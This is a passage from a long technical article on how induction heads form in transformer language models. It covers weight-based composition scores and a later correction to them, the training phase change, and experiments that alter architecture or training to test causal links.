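In a real model nobody knows in advance which of the 169 terms matter. To find out, Elhage and colleagues measured how much of what an earlier head writes is read by a later one. For K-composition the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F} \;-\; \text{the average value for random matrices of the same shapes}.$$

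The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the earlier head writes only to directions that the later head does not read from, the product of the two matrices is zero. For Q-composition, in which the later head builds its queries from the earlier head's output, the formula is the same but with $W_{QK}$ transposed. For V-composition, in which the later head copies the earlier head's output onward, the later head's $W_{OV}$ replaces $W_{QK}$.

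The subtraction matters because the raw ratios are small. For random matrices in a 768-number residual stream, the ratio is about $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.036. Two heads that each use 64 directions equally and overlap perfectly reach only $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125. In the six-number example above, the ratio is 0.58 and the random value is about 0.41.

Most pairs of heads in the two-layer model had composition scores well below those of random matrices, so they mostly interacted little. The exceptions were the K-composition scores between a few second-layer heads and one first-layer head. That first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and to a lesser extent to the current token and the token two places back. Those second-layer heads were the induction heads.

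### Testing for matching and copying

A large composition score means the later head's keys depend on what the earlier head wrote. It does not mean the later head attends to matching tokens, since a head that avoided them would score just as high. Elhage and colleagues tested for matching separately, using eigenvalues.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or flips, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. Consider the full OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, where $W_U$ is the matrix that converts the residual stream to logits. It takes a token that the head attends to and gives the effect on every token's logit. A positive eigenvalue identifies a group of tokens that raise their own logits when the head attends to them, which is roughly what copying means. The summary statistic is

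$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. An identity matrix, which copies perfectly, scores 1. A matrix that turns A into B, B into C and C into A scores 0. Random matrices have positive and negative eigenvalues in equal measure, so they also come out near 0. Applied to the matrix $W$ in the K-composition term, the same statistic tests whether the head prefers matching tokens.

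Elhage and colleagues plotted the matching statistic against the copying statistic for each head in the two-layer model. All the induction heads fell in the corner where both statistics were most positive.

A positive OV circuit, which indicates copying, is necessary for an induction head but too common to identify one. In their one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads copied by the same test, although none could do induction. Induction heads are unusual because they combine copying with strong matching through the previous-token term.

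The statistic can also mislead. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ -1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues of about 2.28 and 0.22, so it scores a perfect 1. Yet its lower right entry is negative, which means that the second token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues accept that such cases exist and describe positive eigenvalues as copying "on average". They also considered counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024), which studies a model with one head in each layer, applies a similarly literal test to matching. For each token, it checks whether the identical token gets the highest attention score through the combined OV and QK path. An average cannot hide a bad entry from that test.

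### Is the test circular?

Elhage and colleagues note that their result might only reflect how they chose the heads. They first noticed these heads because of their unusually high K-composition, and then tested the K-composition term.

They reply that the composition measure ignores sign. A large product of matrices need not have positive eigenvalues, so the heads could easily have landed near 0 or at −1. K-composition also has no bearing on the OV circuit, which turned out positive for every head. The reply is good, but it rests on a handful of heads in one model.

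Olsson and colleagues later supplied a check that does not depend on choosing heads this way. For every head after the first layer, they calculated a weight-based measure of matching:

1. Score each earlier head by how much it attends to the previous token on a sample text.
2. Calculate the matrix $W$ for the K-composition term through each earlier head.
3. Add these matrices together, weighting each by the score from step 1.
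4. Take the trace of the result, which is the sum of its diagonal entries and also the sum of its eigenvalues.

In the small attention-only models, this trace correlated well with the prefix-matching score, and the eigenvalue statistic for the OV circuit correlated well with the copying score. Heads that behave like induction heads therefore tend to have the predicted term in their weights. Step 1 uses attention patterns, so the trace is not computed from the weights alone, but those patterns come from the earlier heads, not the head being tested.

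### The 2023 correction

The diagram of composition scores in the original paper was wrong. Chris Olah, one of its authors, explained the error in a correction that Elhage and colleagues' paper now carries. The team had written a software library to speed up calculations with long products of matrices. For the trace and the eigenvalues, one can move a matrix from the front of a product to the back without changing the answer, and the smaller product that results is much quicker to compute. The library did the same for the Frobenius norm, where the trick is invalid. Instead of

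$$\lVert W_Q^\top W_K W_O W_V \rVert_F \quad\text{it computed}\quad \lVert W_K W_O W_V W_Q^\top \rVert_F$$

or another rearrangement, with $W_Q$ and $W_K$ from the later head and $W_O$ and $W_V$ from the earlier one.

The mistaken version includes the product $W_V W_Q^\top$, which is large only if the later head's query uses the same directions that the earlier head copied from. An induction head meets this condition because its query is the current token and the previous-token head copies tokens. Other kinds of composition may not meet it. If the later head in the six-number example built its query from the record block instead of the current-token block, it would still read the previous-token head's output through its keys. The correct ratio would still be 0.58, but the mistaken one would be 0. The bug therefore turned the measure into a detector for induction that missed much of the other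 composition in the model.

In the corrected diagram, the K-composition between the induction heads and the previous-token head is as important as in the original. But there is more composition overall, and two of the induction heads also compose with a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. The original claim that only one first-layer head took part in significant composition was therefore false.

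The extra head fits a more elaborate form of induction that Elhage and colleagues had already described in other models. A term of the form $A^{-1} \otimes A^{-2} \otimes W$ shifts the query side by one token and the key side by two, so it compares the token before the current one with the token two places before the target. Together with the basic term, it lets a head match a repeated pair of tokens. Scherlis also found heads that match pairs. Even this two-layer model therefore goes beyond the minimal mechanism, in which one previous-token head feeds one induction head.

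The correction also slightly weakens the reply on circularity. The faulty measure favoured heads whose queries and keys were already suited to matching, so the selection was closer to the eigenvalue test than the team realised. The main point of the reply still holds, because the measure did not depend on sign and was unrelated to copying.

### Larger models

The composition measure worked less well when *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) applied it to GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

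Merullo and colleagues then split each head's matrix into components, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and scored the components individually. This worked for some connections. For example, GPT-2 small has heads that stop a later head from copying the wrong name, so that "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" ends with "Mary". One component of such a head connected to the later head more strongly than its other components did, by five standard deviations. But Merullo and colleagues found no comparable channel of one or two dimensions for their example of K-composition, the link from previous-token heads to induction heads. The reason may lie more in the method than in the link. A signal to avoid the first name fits in a single dimension, but a record of the previous token has to distinguish tens of thousands of possibilities and probably needs many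 dimensions.

In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) argue that the original measure gives too much weight to the few directions in which a head's weights are largest. Their alternative measures how much the directions one head writes to overlap with those another reads from, regardless of the size of the weights. If two heads share 10 directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the overlap is 10. The maximum for heads of GPT-2 small's size is 64.

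They compared the two measures on a public two-layer attention-only model, using its two strongest previous-token heads and its two strongest induction heads. The overlap measure was large for the links from both previous-token heads to the top induction head, and small for every other pair. The original measure, although designed for this kind of model, detected only one of those two links and gave fairly high values to many unrelated pairs.

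In GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues again found large overlaps between what previous-token heads write and what the keys of induction heads read. For key connections, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.84 across all pairs of heads, but −0.11 among pairs in the top 3% on either measure. Keeping only pairs that are extreme on at least one measure inevitably lowers the correlation somewhat, but the disagreement is still a serious practical problem because researchers would go on to study the top pairs.

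An overlap shows only that one head can read what another writes. The calculation for keys leaves out the later head's $W_Q$ and the earlier head's $W_V$, so it cannot test whether the later head attends on the basis of a match. Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, a previous-token head, also overlaps strongly with the keys of many other heads, as one would expect if its output were useful for more than induction.

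### Induction by shifting positions

GPT-2 is another complication, because Olsson and colleagues report evidence that it uses the pointer-arithmetic mechanism, which shifts stored positions and works without a previous-token head.

A simplified position code shows how the weights can do this. Let position $j$ have the code $(\cos \omega j, \sin \omega j)$, a point on a circle that moves by the angle $\omega$ with each token. Rotating the code for any position by $\omega$ gives the code for the next one, and a rotation is just a matrix, so a head's weights can perform it. On A B C A, the steps are:

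1. At the final A, an earlier head attends to the first A, because the tokens match, and copies its position code (position 1) into the residual stream at position 4.
2. The induction head uses this code to build its query, and its weights rotate the code forward by one position, from 1 to 2.
3. The keys contain the position codes of their own tokens, so the query matches position 2, which is B.

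The score for position $j$ is $\cos \omega(j-2)$. If $\omega$ is 45 degrees, the four positions score 0.71, 1, 0.71 and 0. A real code combines many angles, which can make the peak at B much sharper.

This mechanism is Q-composition, because information moves on the query side. An induction head behaves the same way under both mechanisms, so Lieberum's example from GPT-2 XL could rely on either. The overlaps that Yamagiwa and colleagues found suggest that at least some induction heads in GPT-2 small use previous-token heads, so the same model may well contain both mechanisms.

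Elhage and colleagues' models, like those that Olsson and colleagues trained, add position information only when computing queries and keys. The information isn't added to the residual stream, so an OV circuit cannot copy it. Rotary attention, a popular way of handling position, also keeps positions out of the residual stream. In such models K-composition is the natural way to connect the two heads, although a model could in principle work out positions and store them.

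### Where the reading stops

Researchers have fully explained very few induction heads from their weights. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier paper reverse-engineered only one, in a small attention-only model, and say they have since reverse-engineered others. Their correlations cover many more heads, but a correlation between two summary scores reveals much less about how a head works than a complete reading of its weights.

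The connection is harder to read from the weights in deeper models. Olsson and colleagues studied a 40-layer model with 40 heads per layer. In that model, 760 earlier heads could contribute directly to the keys of a head in the twentieth layer, and there are far more routes that pass through several heads in turn.

MLP layers are the more fundamental obstacle. Unlike an attention head with a fixed pattern, an MLP layer applies a non-linear function to the residual stream, so the effect of one contribution depends on what else the stream contains. MLP layers also hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer induction heads in any model with MLP layers. One can still multiply out the direct path from a previous-token head to an induction head in such a model, as Yamagiwa and colleagues in effect did for GPT-2 small. But an MLP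 layer between the two heads may also read the previous-token head's output and pass on an altered version, and no product of weight matrices describes that route.

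## The sudden change during training

Researchers can watch a model's heads form even when its weights are too hard to read. Olsson and colleagues took the same measurements on snapshots of their models from throughout training. In every model with more than one layer, induction heads appeared during a short period early in training, and several other measurements changed at the same time. The team calls this the phase change and compares it to ice melting.

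### What changes

The in-context learning score, which compares the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text, is below 0.15 nats until a model has trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. It reaches about 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and then stays there. In the large models, this rise happens roughly 1–2% of the way through training. Large and small models end up with about the same score. Both the sudden rise and the similar final scores are odd, because most abilities improve gradually and are better in larger models.

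The prefix-matching scores of some heads jump in the same window. The team chose the window from the slope of the in-context learning score, so that score was bound to change inside it. But they did not use attention to choose it, so their method does not explain why prefix matching jumps at the same time, and the shared timing needs another explanation.

The ordinary training loss also changes in this window. It usually falls more and more slowly, but here it falls faster for a while, leaving the only visible bump in the whole curve. The loss averages over so many tokens that most new abilities, such as arithmetic, would not visibly change it, so whatever happens here must affect a lot of text.

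For the last measurement, the team picked one token from each of 10,000 texts and recorded how well every snapshot predicted those tokens, which gave a list of 10,000 numbers per snapshot. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most, reduces each list to a point on a plane. The points for a model's successive snapshots form a path, and these paths turn sharply during the phase change.

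One-layer models form no induction heads and develop little in-context learning. Their loss curves have no bump, and their training paths do not turn.

The result does not seem to depend on the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens. Before the phase change, predictions mostly stop improving after about the 50th token of a text, but after the phase change they keep improving well beyond it. The team did not change the learning rate schedule or any similar setting when the phase change occurred.

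Olsson and colleagues trained nearly all their models on the same tokens in the same order, but the small models they trained only on books changed in the same way. This suggests that the change was not set off by something particular to the shared data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces which training examples contribute most to induction heads and finds them spread evenly through training, even though the heads' scores jump. This also counts against a special batch of data having caused the change.

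### Two names in Harry Potter

To see what the models had learned, Olsson and colleagues compared predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book from before and after the phase change. Most of the differences involved repeated tokens.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" follows two tokens in detail. "The Dursleys" appears several times in the passage, and the tokeniser splits it into four tokens, ending in "leys". During the phase change, the loss on "leys" in one of these repeats falls sharply. The other token is "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter". Both earlier uses of "Mrs" came before "Dursley", so after the phase change the model predicts "D", and its loss on "Potter" rises.

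The mistake is better evidence of copying than the success. A model could get better at predicting "leys" in many ways, for instance by learning more about how names are spelled. It is hard to see why general progress would make "Potter" less predictable, but copying whatever followed "Mrs" last time would cause exactly this error. Still, this is one passage, which the team calls "anecdata", and it shows only that the model has started to copy, not which heads do the copying.

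### Coincidence and cause

Olsson and colleagues argue that two sharp changes would be unlikely to coincide in so many models unless they were connected. That seems right, but the changes could be connected in several ways, and the team lists three reasons for caution.

The first problem is coarse timing. If the 200 snapshots of each small model are evenly spaced, about 50 of them fall inside the window, but each full-scale model has only 14 or 15 snapshots in total. If two unrelated changes each happened at a random point among 15 snapshots, they would fall in the same gap one time in 14. Real changes also tend to cluster early in training, which makes an accidental match more likely. More frequent snapshots can fix this. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) found the public Pythia checkpoints too far apart around the change, and so retrained a 14-million-parameter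 version with a checkpoint every 100 steps.

A shared cause is a more serious problem, because more snapshots would not rule it out. The phase change may be the point when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. Induction heads would then appear at the same time as other mechanisms that need two layers, and those other mechanisms might do much of the in-context learning. The one-layer models fit this explanation just as well, since they cannot combine heads across layers. Olsson and colleagues consider it the most compelling alternative for large models, which have many more heads that could form other mechanisms.

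If a model is small enough, researchers can check for hidden causes by tracking everything that changes during training. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* does this for a toy model whose training can be described by 19 quantities. Three of them make up an induction head, and their growth drives the drop in loss. But the toy task leaves the model little else to learn. In a language model, researchers would have to stop one mechanism and see whether the others still develop, as *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) does by suppressing copying throughout training.

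The third reason for caution is that the way the model works may change after the phase change even though the score stays steady. If the loss at the 50th token falls from 3.4 nats just after the phase change to 2.6 at the end of training, and the score stays at 0.4, the loss at the 500th token must fall from 3.0 to 2.2. The score doesn't show what produced that improvement. Olsson and colleagues therefore think the case for induction heads is stronger at the time of the phase change than at the end of training.

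*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) screened every head in about ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. When induction first appears in OLMoE, its two strongest induction heads have selectivity ratios of 165 and 156. By the end of training, these ratios have fallen to 3 and 1, and other heads have taken over. In all three models, the first and final sets of induction heads share only about a third of their combined members. In OLMo, the overlap is low entirely because other heads join later. Xu did not track the in-context learning score, but the result shows that a model can keep the ability to do induction while the heads responsible change. A head may therefore be specialised at one stage of training and not at another.

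Barez and colleagues point out that removing heads from a finished model can show that the model depends on them now, but not that the ability developed because they formed.

### Which head forms first

If induction heads rely on previous-token heads, one might expect the previous-token heads to form first. The public checkpoints of large models are mostly too far apart in training to show whether this happens.

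In the models that Xu studied, both kinds of head form within the first 0.3 to 2.1% of training. These percentages say more about the length of training than about the heads. Pythia 1B trained on 300 billion tokens, OLMo on about 3 trillion and OLMoE on about 5 trillion, so the range works out at roughly 6 to 20 billion tokens. Even those figures depend on which checkpoints are available:

| Model | Earliest checkpoint (tokens) | At least 3 induction heads | At least 30 previous-token heads |
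|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million | 6 billion | 6 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 23 billion | 117 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion |

Xu's Pythia checkpoints jump from 1.1 billion to 6.3 billion training tokens, and the entire phase change that Olsson and colleagues saw could fall between them. OLMoE already has both kinds of head at its first public checkpoint. In OLMo, induction heads seem to form long before previous-token heads, but the table compares the first three induction heads with the first thirty previous-token heads, and a single good previous-token head might supply all the induction heads.

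The same problem affects Xu's closer study of a 124-million-parameter model. Xu recorded when each head's output began to vary widely from text to text, a sign that the head had started to respond to content. The five induction heads reached this point at step 840 on average, and the nine previous-token heads at step 1,556. But the earliest heads of both kinds reached it at step 800. The late previous-token heads raise their group's average, and nothing suggests that induction depended on those heads developing first.

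Studies that follow the relevant heads more closely find that previous-token heads start to form before induction heads, as expected. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) tracks a small language model in which two first-layer heads eventually feed two induction heads. The previous-token scores of the first pair rise from about step 6,500 to step 17,000. The prefix-matching scores of the second pair start to rise later in that period, at about step 8,500.

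Li (2026), in *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, examined 22 checkpoints each of Pythia 160M and 410M. In both models, the score of the main previous-token head rises from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, or between about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. Induction follows in roughly the same window, as does the K-composition between the two kinds of head, which starts no higher than in a random network. K-composition is more informative than the two heads' scores alone because it measures the connection between them. However, Li identified the previous-token head in the finished model and then traced it back through earlier checkpoints. Before the change, its weights did not reliably distinguish it from the other heads.

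Previous-token heads form before induction heads, but this is only weak evidence that induction heads depend on them. Previous-token heads have other uses and need only positional information, so they would probably form early even if induction never used them. The reverse order would be much more informative, because induction heads that worked in a model with no previous-token head could not be relying on one. Timing could therefore count against dependence, but so far it has not clearly done so. Li concludes that only intervention can settle whether a model needs a particular feature of its weights, and the same applies to the link between the heads.

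### Why the change is sudden

A common explanation for the sudden change, described in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024), is that neither head reduces the loss much without the other. Training would then do little to strengthen either head until both had begun to form by chance. This can be only partly true for real text, since previous-token heads are useful by themselves.

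An early study of a simpler task shows in more detail how two layers can slow each other's learning. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. Most of their chains had two or three symbols. They drew new random probabilities for every sequence, so a model had to estimate them from the sequence instead of memorising them.

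Take a chain with symbols 1 and 2. After a 1, the next symbol is 1 with probability 0.9, and after a 2 it is 1 with probability 0.3. In the long run, three quarters of the symbols are 1s. Given a long enough sequence, three strategies perform as follows:

| Strategy | Predicted probability of 1 after a 1 | After a 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess evenly | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 nats |
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 nats |
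| Count what followed the current symbol | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.40 nats |

The last strategy is a statistical form of induction. The head attends to every symbol that followed an earlier 2, not just to one of them, so its output reflects how often each symbol came next. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of times that symbol $j$ has followed symbol $i$, $N_i$ is the total number of symbols that have followed $i$, and $k$ is the number of different symbols, the best estimate for the chains they mainly used is

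$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{c_{ij} + 1}{N_i + k}.$$

For example, if ten symbols have followed a 2 and three of them were 1s, the estimated probability of a 1 after a 2 is $(3+1)/(10+2)$, or one third.

The two-layer models went through the strategies in the order of the table. They quickly learned to count symbols, stayed at that level for a long time, and then suddenly switched to the third strategy, which one-layer models never did. By the end, the first layer attended to the previous symbol, and the second layer attended to the symbols that had followed earlier copies of the current one.

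To explain the delay, Edelman and colleagues analysed a simplified model with two sets of weights. One set determines how far back the first layer attends, and the other determines which symbols the second layer matches. Starting from uniform weights, the first step of training pushes the second layer towards matching identical symbols. But it pushes the first layer mainly towards the current symbol, which is no use for induction. Attention to the previous symbol becomes dominant only in the second step, because it starts to help once the second layer has begun to match.

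This simplified model learns the matching half of the circuit first, although the evidence for the same order in the full transformers is less clear. An induction head's matching weights may therefore be nearly finished while its attention still looks wrong, because no earlier head is supplying the records it needs. Attention scores would then show the previous-token head forming first, even though training had shaped the induction head's matching weights earlier.

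The simpler strategy also seems to delay induction. When the team trained transformers on chains where counting symbols gave no useful information, the models learned induction much faster and without the long plateau.

These results strengthen the causal case by showing that forming an induction circuit can by itself produce a sudden drop in loss. But nothing else could reduce the loss that far on this task, whereas a language model learns many other things at the same time, so the shared-cause problem remains.

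### Predicting when it happens

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, asked what determines the timing in language models. They trained models with 50 million to 350 million parameters on up to a billion tokens of English web text, and added public Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each one, they found the point at which the best prefix-matching score starts to climb. A short formula predicts it well:

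$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38},$$

where $N$ is the number of training tokens, $B$ is the batch size (the number of texts the model processes before each update to its weights), and $C$ is the number of tokens in each text. The predicted and observed values have a correlation of 0.986.

With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size raises the number of tokens by 55% but reduces the number of updates by 23%. The Pythia models use 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens per update, for which the formula gives about 820 million tokens. This roughly agrees with Li's observations, since the formula gives the point where the rise begins.

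The number of parameters made no significant difference to the timing, which fits Olsson and colleagues' finding that models of very different sizes changed in the same window. This also suggests that the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens mainly reflects how Anthropic trained those models. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their settings with three random seeds each and got very similar timings, so the timing does not appear to be due to chance in single training runs.

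In the sample run, the model's accuracy at completing repeated sequences improves shortly after the heads' scores do. The delay alone does not show that the change in the heads caused the improvement, because accuracy counts a prediction only when the correct token ranks first. If that token moves from last place to second among 50,257, accuracy does not change. The token's average rank improves at about the same time as the heads' scores.

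The formula predicts when induction heads form, but it does not test whether they cause in-context learning. Other mechanisms may follow a similar schedule. Aoyama and Wilcox had earlier found that batch size has a similar effect on when grammar-following attention patterns emerge. Two mechanisms that respond to the same training settings could appear together without either causing the other.

The same study gives a better idea of why induction heads form at all. The team generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real text and varied two properties. Frequency is the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token, such as the second A in "A B ... A". Reliability is how often B then follows again. Across 60 models, induction heads formed only when both were high enough, and reliability mattered more than twice as much. The fitted boundary is

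$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

The same continuation has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are repeats of this kind, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are.

In real text, reducing the number of repeated pairs made the scores climb less steeply but did not significantly change when the climb began. No induction heads formed with texts of 16 tokens or fewer, which contain few repeats. But in generated text where each token was otherwise independent of the one before it, even very frequent and reliable repetition did not produce heads with high prefix-matching scores.

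These experiments make it fairly clear that models form induction heads because copying helps them predict repetitive text. But the experiments measured only the heads and the copying of repeated sequences, so they don't show how much of the wider in-context learning score the heads explain.

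## Changing the architecture or the data and watching what forms

When two things appear together in ordinary training, a third may have caused both. If a researcher changes when one forms and the timing of the other shifts too, that is much better evidence that they are connected. The strength of this evidence depends on how narrow the change is, because a change that helps induction heads form may also help other mechanisms.

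### Building the shift into the keys

One-layer models do not go through the phase change, but they differ from deeper models in many ways. To isolate the difference that matters for induction, Olsson and colleagues trained models with "smeared keys", in which every head's keys depend on the previous token as well as the current one. Training sets one extra number $\alpha$ for each head, and the key at position $j$ becomes

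$$\sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1},$$

where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns $\alpha$ into a number between 0 and 1. This builds the previous-token head's work into the architecture.

Take the text A B C A after a start token, and suppose that the query at the final A scores 1 against an ordinary key for A and 0 against any other key. The scores then depend on $\sigma(\alpha)$ as follows:

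| $\sigma(\alpha)$ | First A | B | C | Final A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |

Training has to adjust only one number per head to shift what the head attends to. When that number is 1, the head behaves like an ordinary head and attends to copies of the current token. When it is 0.1, the head attends to B, as an induction head should.

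The altered one-layer model went through the phase change, but its unaltered control did not. The altered two-layer model went through it earlier than its control. The in-context learning score changed as the induction heads formed.

This result counts against the main rival explanation of the phase change, that it marks the point when a model learns to combine layers in general. The jump still happened in a one-layer model, which has no layers to combine. The result does not rule out a narrower explanation, that the jump came from some other use of shifted keys. For example, a head could attend to the token that followed "Mr" earlier in the text, regardless of the current token, and make that surname more likely. This would help the model predict late tokens but would not be induction.

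So in small models shifted keys are enough to produce the jump. The alteration supplies these keys without a previous-token head, so the experiment doesn't show where an ordinary model gets them. An ordinary model might also not need shifted keys, as in the pointer-arithmetic mechanism. Olsson and colleagues present altered models of only two sizes, with one training run each. They call induction heads the "minimal mechanism" for a large gain in in-context learning, and they rate this experiment as weak evidence about large models.

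### Supplying one part and training the rest

Singh and colleagues intervened on much smaller pieces of the computation. Their networks had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Each input was a sequence such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the correct next label is 0. The letters stand for images of handwritten characters, and the digits for labels that changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network could not memorise the pairings. With five possible labels, random guessing is right 20% of the time. The networks quickly reached 50% accuracy by choosing between the two labels in the sequence, stayed there for a while, and then jumped to 99.99%.

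To find out what held them back, the team used a method they call clamping. Throughout training, they replaced chosen activations with the ones a perfect component would produce, and let training adjust everything else. They could not just freeze weights from a finished network, because the second layer's learning speed depended on whether those weights came from the same random starting point. The second layer has to learn where in the residual stream the first layer writes.

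They tried this on a circuit with a single active induction head:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention in one head | Writing the record, matching, copying the label | Almost the same |
| Previous-token attention and the record it writes | Matching, copying the label | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
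| Copying the label | Previous-token head, matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Correct attention in the induction head | Copying the label | Smooth decline |
| Previous-token head and copying the label | Matching | Nearly smooth decline |

The sudden drop goes away only when one part is left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts have to form: the previous-token head, the matching in the induction head, and the copying of the label. Earlier researchers had mostly focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy.

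A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why parts that depend on each other learn slowly. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of the three parts, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. The push that training gives to $a$ is

$$bc\,(1-abc).$$

If all three strengths are 0.1, the push is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as strong. Each part grows slowly while the others are weak, and once they have all grown a little they speed each other up.

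Smeared keys brought the phase change forward, whereas perfect previous-token attention made little difference here. Besides supplying that attention, smearing puts the previous token's key directly into the key that the query is compared with. It is therefore fairer to compare smearing with the clamp that supplied both the attention and the record, and that clamp did speed up learning.

Singh and colleagues also show that intervening on a saved checkpoint can measure how good a component is at that moment but cannot identify what delayed it. They took checkpoints from ordinary training, gave the induction head perfect attention in each one, and recorded the loss. Copying appeared to emerge suddenly. When they used clamping during training instead, copying improved smoothly, so the sudden change came from copying being held up by the other parts.

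Training on more kinds of character slowed learning to match but not learning to copy, while training on more labels slowed learning to copy but not learning to match. This supports the idea that an induction head's QK and OV circuits are separate learning problems.

However, attention to the right token was not strictly necessary. When the team forced one second-layer head to attend only to the wrong label, the network learned to copy both labels from the sequence and subtract the wrong one.

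### Which heads feed which

In the trained network, three first-layer heads (numbers 1, 2 and 5) attended to the previous token. To see how the second layer used these heads, Singh and colleagues removed their output while keeping either the second layer's attention patterns or its value vectors at their original values. If a head matters only for where later heads attend, removing it should do no harm while the patterns are fixed.

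| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention patterns held | Accuracy with values held |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five | 34.27% | 99.32% |

The previous-token heads affect where the second layer attends and the other five affect what it copies, which is unusually clear evidence that the heads are specialised.

With attention patterns held fixed, removing all eight first-layer heads left 55% accuracy, which is higher than when only the five were removed. Without those five, the output of the previous-token heads apparently interferes with copying, so the second layer's values do pick up something from it.

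The team tested every combination of one first-layer head and one second-layer head, with all the others switched off and the values held fixed. First-layer head 2 could drive three induction heads, head 5 could drive two, and head 1 could drive one, so the heads did not form one-to-one pairs. The best pair reached 90% accuracy. Weight-based composition scores identified the strongest links in the same network but were much noisier than these tests.

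In this network, induction heads depend on previous-token heads as a group, and several of the connections between them are redundant. The task makes this dependence likely, because only the final answer is rewarded and previous-token heads have no other use in it. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether previous-token heads in a language model exist mainly for induction.

### From nineteen numbers to three

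*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* studies a similar task in a network simple enough to describe completely. The network has two layers with one head each, followed by a matrix that produces the answer. The input is $N$ item-label pairs followed by a repeat of one of the items. Items, labels and position codes are random vectors of length $D$. Each label's position code is a fixed rearrangement of its item's code, so the first layer can learn which item comes just before each label. Each layer appends its output to the existing vector instead of summing the two, so information from different sources never overlaps.

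The network has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 if $D$ is 64. The paper proves that 19 numbers are enough to describe them all throughout training. Rotating every item and label in the same way leaves the data statistically unchanged, so on average training cannot favour any direction. A block of weights that is unaffected by every such rotation must be a multiple of the identity matrix. Blocks that act on positions can also include a multiple of the fixed rearrangement. Weights that start at zero therefore keep this form, and only the 19 multipliers can change. The proof assumes that training starts exactly from zero and averages over all possible data at every step, but a model trained in the usual way, on random batches, ended up with the predicted structure.

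Three of the 19 numbers grew large:

- In the first layer, one number makes each label attend to the item before it.
- In the second layer, one makes the final item attend to the label that has picked up a matching item.
- In the output matrix, one turns the label that the second layer retrieved into the answer.

Together they form a previous-token head that feeds an induction head. When the network was trained again with the other 16 numbers fixed at zero, the loss followed almost the same path and fell slightly sooner, so the circuit did not depend on anything else in the network to form, even temporarily.

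The 19 numbers include those the pointer-arithmetic mechanism would need, so training could have produced that mechanism. It produced previous-token attention instead, which is some evidence for the usual account, although only for one artificial task.

More surprisingly, the paper proves that the output number always grows first, the matching number second and previous-token attention last, when only these three numbers can change and under some further simplifying assumptions. An untrained first layer spreads its attention evenly over everything so far. The third item is at position 5, so its own label, at position 6, gives it one sixth of its attention, while the next label, at position 8, gives it one eighth. Each label therefore carries slightly more information about its own item than later labels do, and the second layer can begin to match on that difference before a proper previous-token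 head exists.

In the toy network, the induction head relies completely on previous-token attention, even though that attention forms last, so the order in which the parts form is a poor guide to which depends on which. In the language models whose heads researchers have followed closely, previous-token heads start to form first. They have other uses there, which may explain the difference.

The time until the whole circuit forms grows with the square of $N$. For long lists, doubling the number of pairs makes training take about four times as long.

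### Removing and repeating training texts

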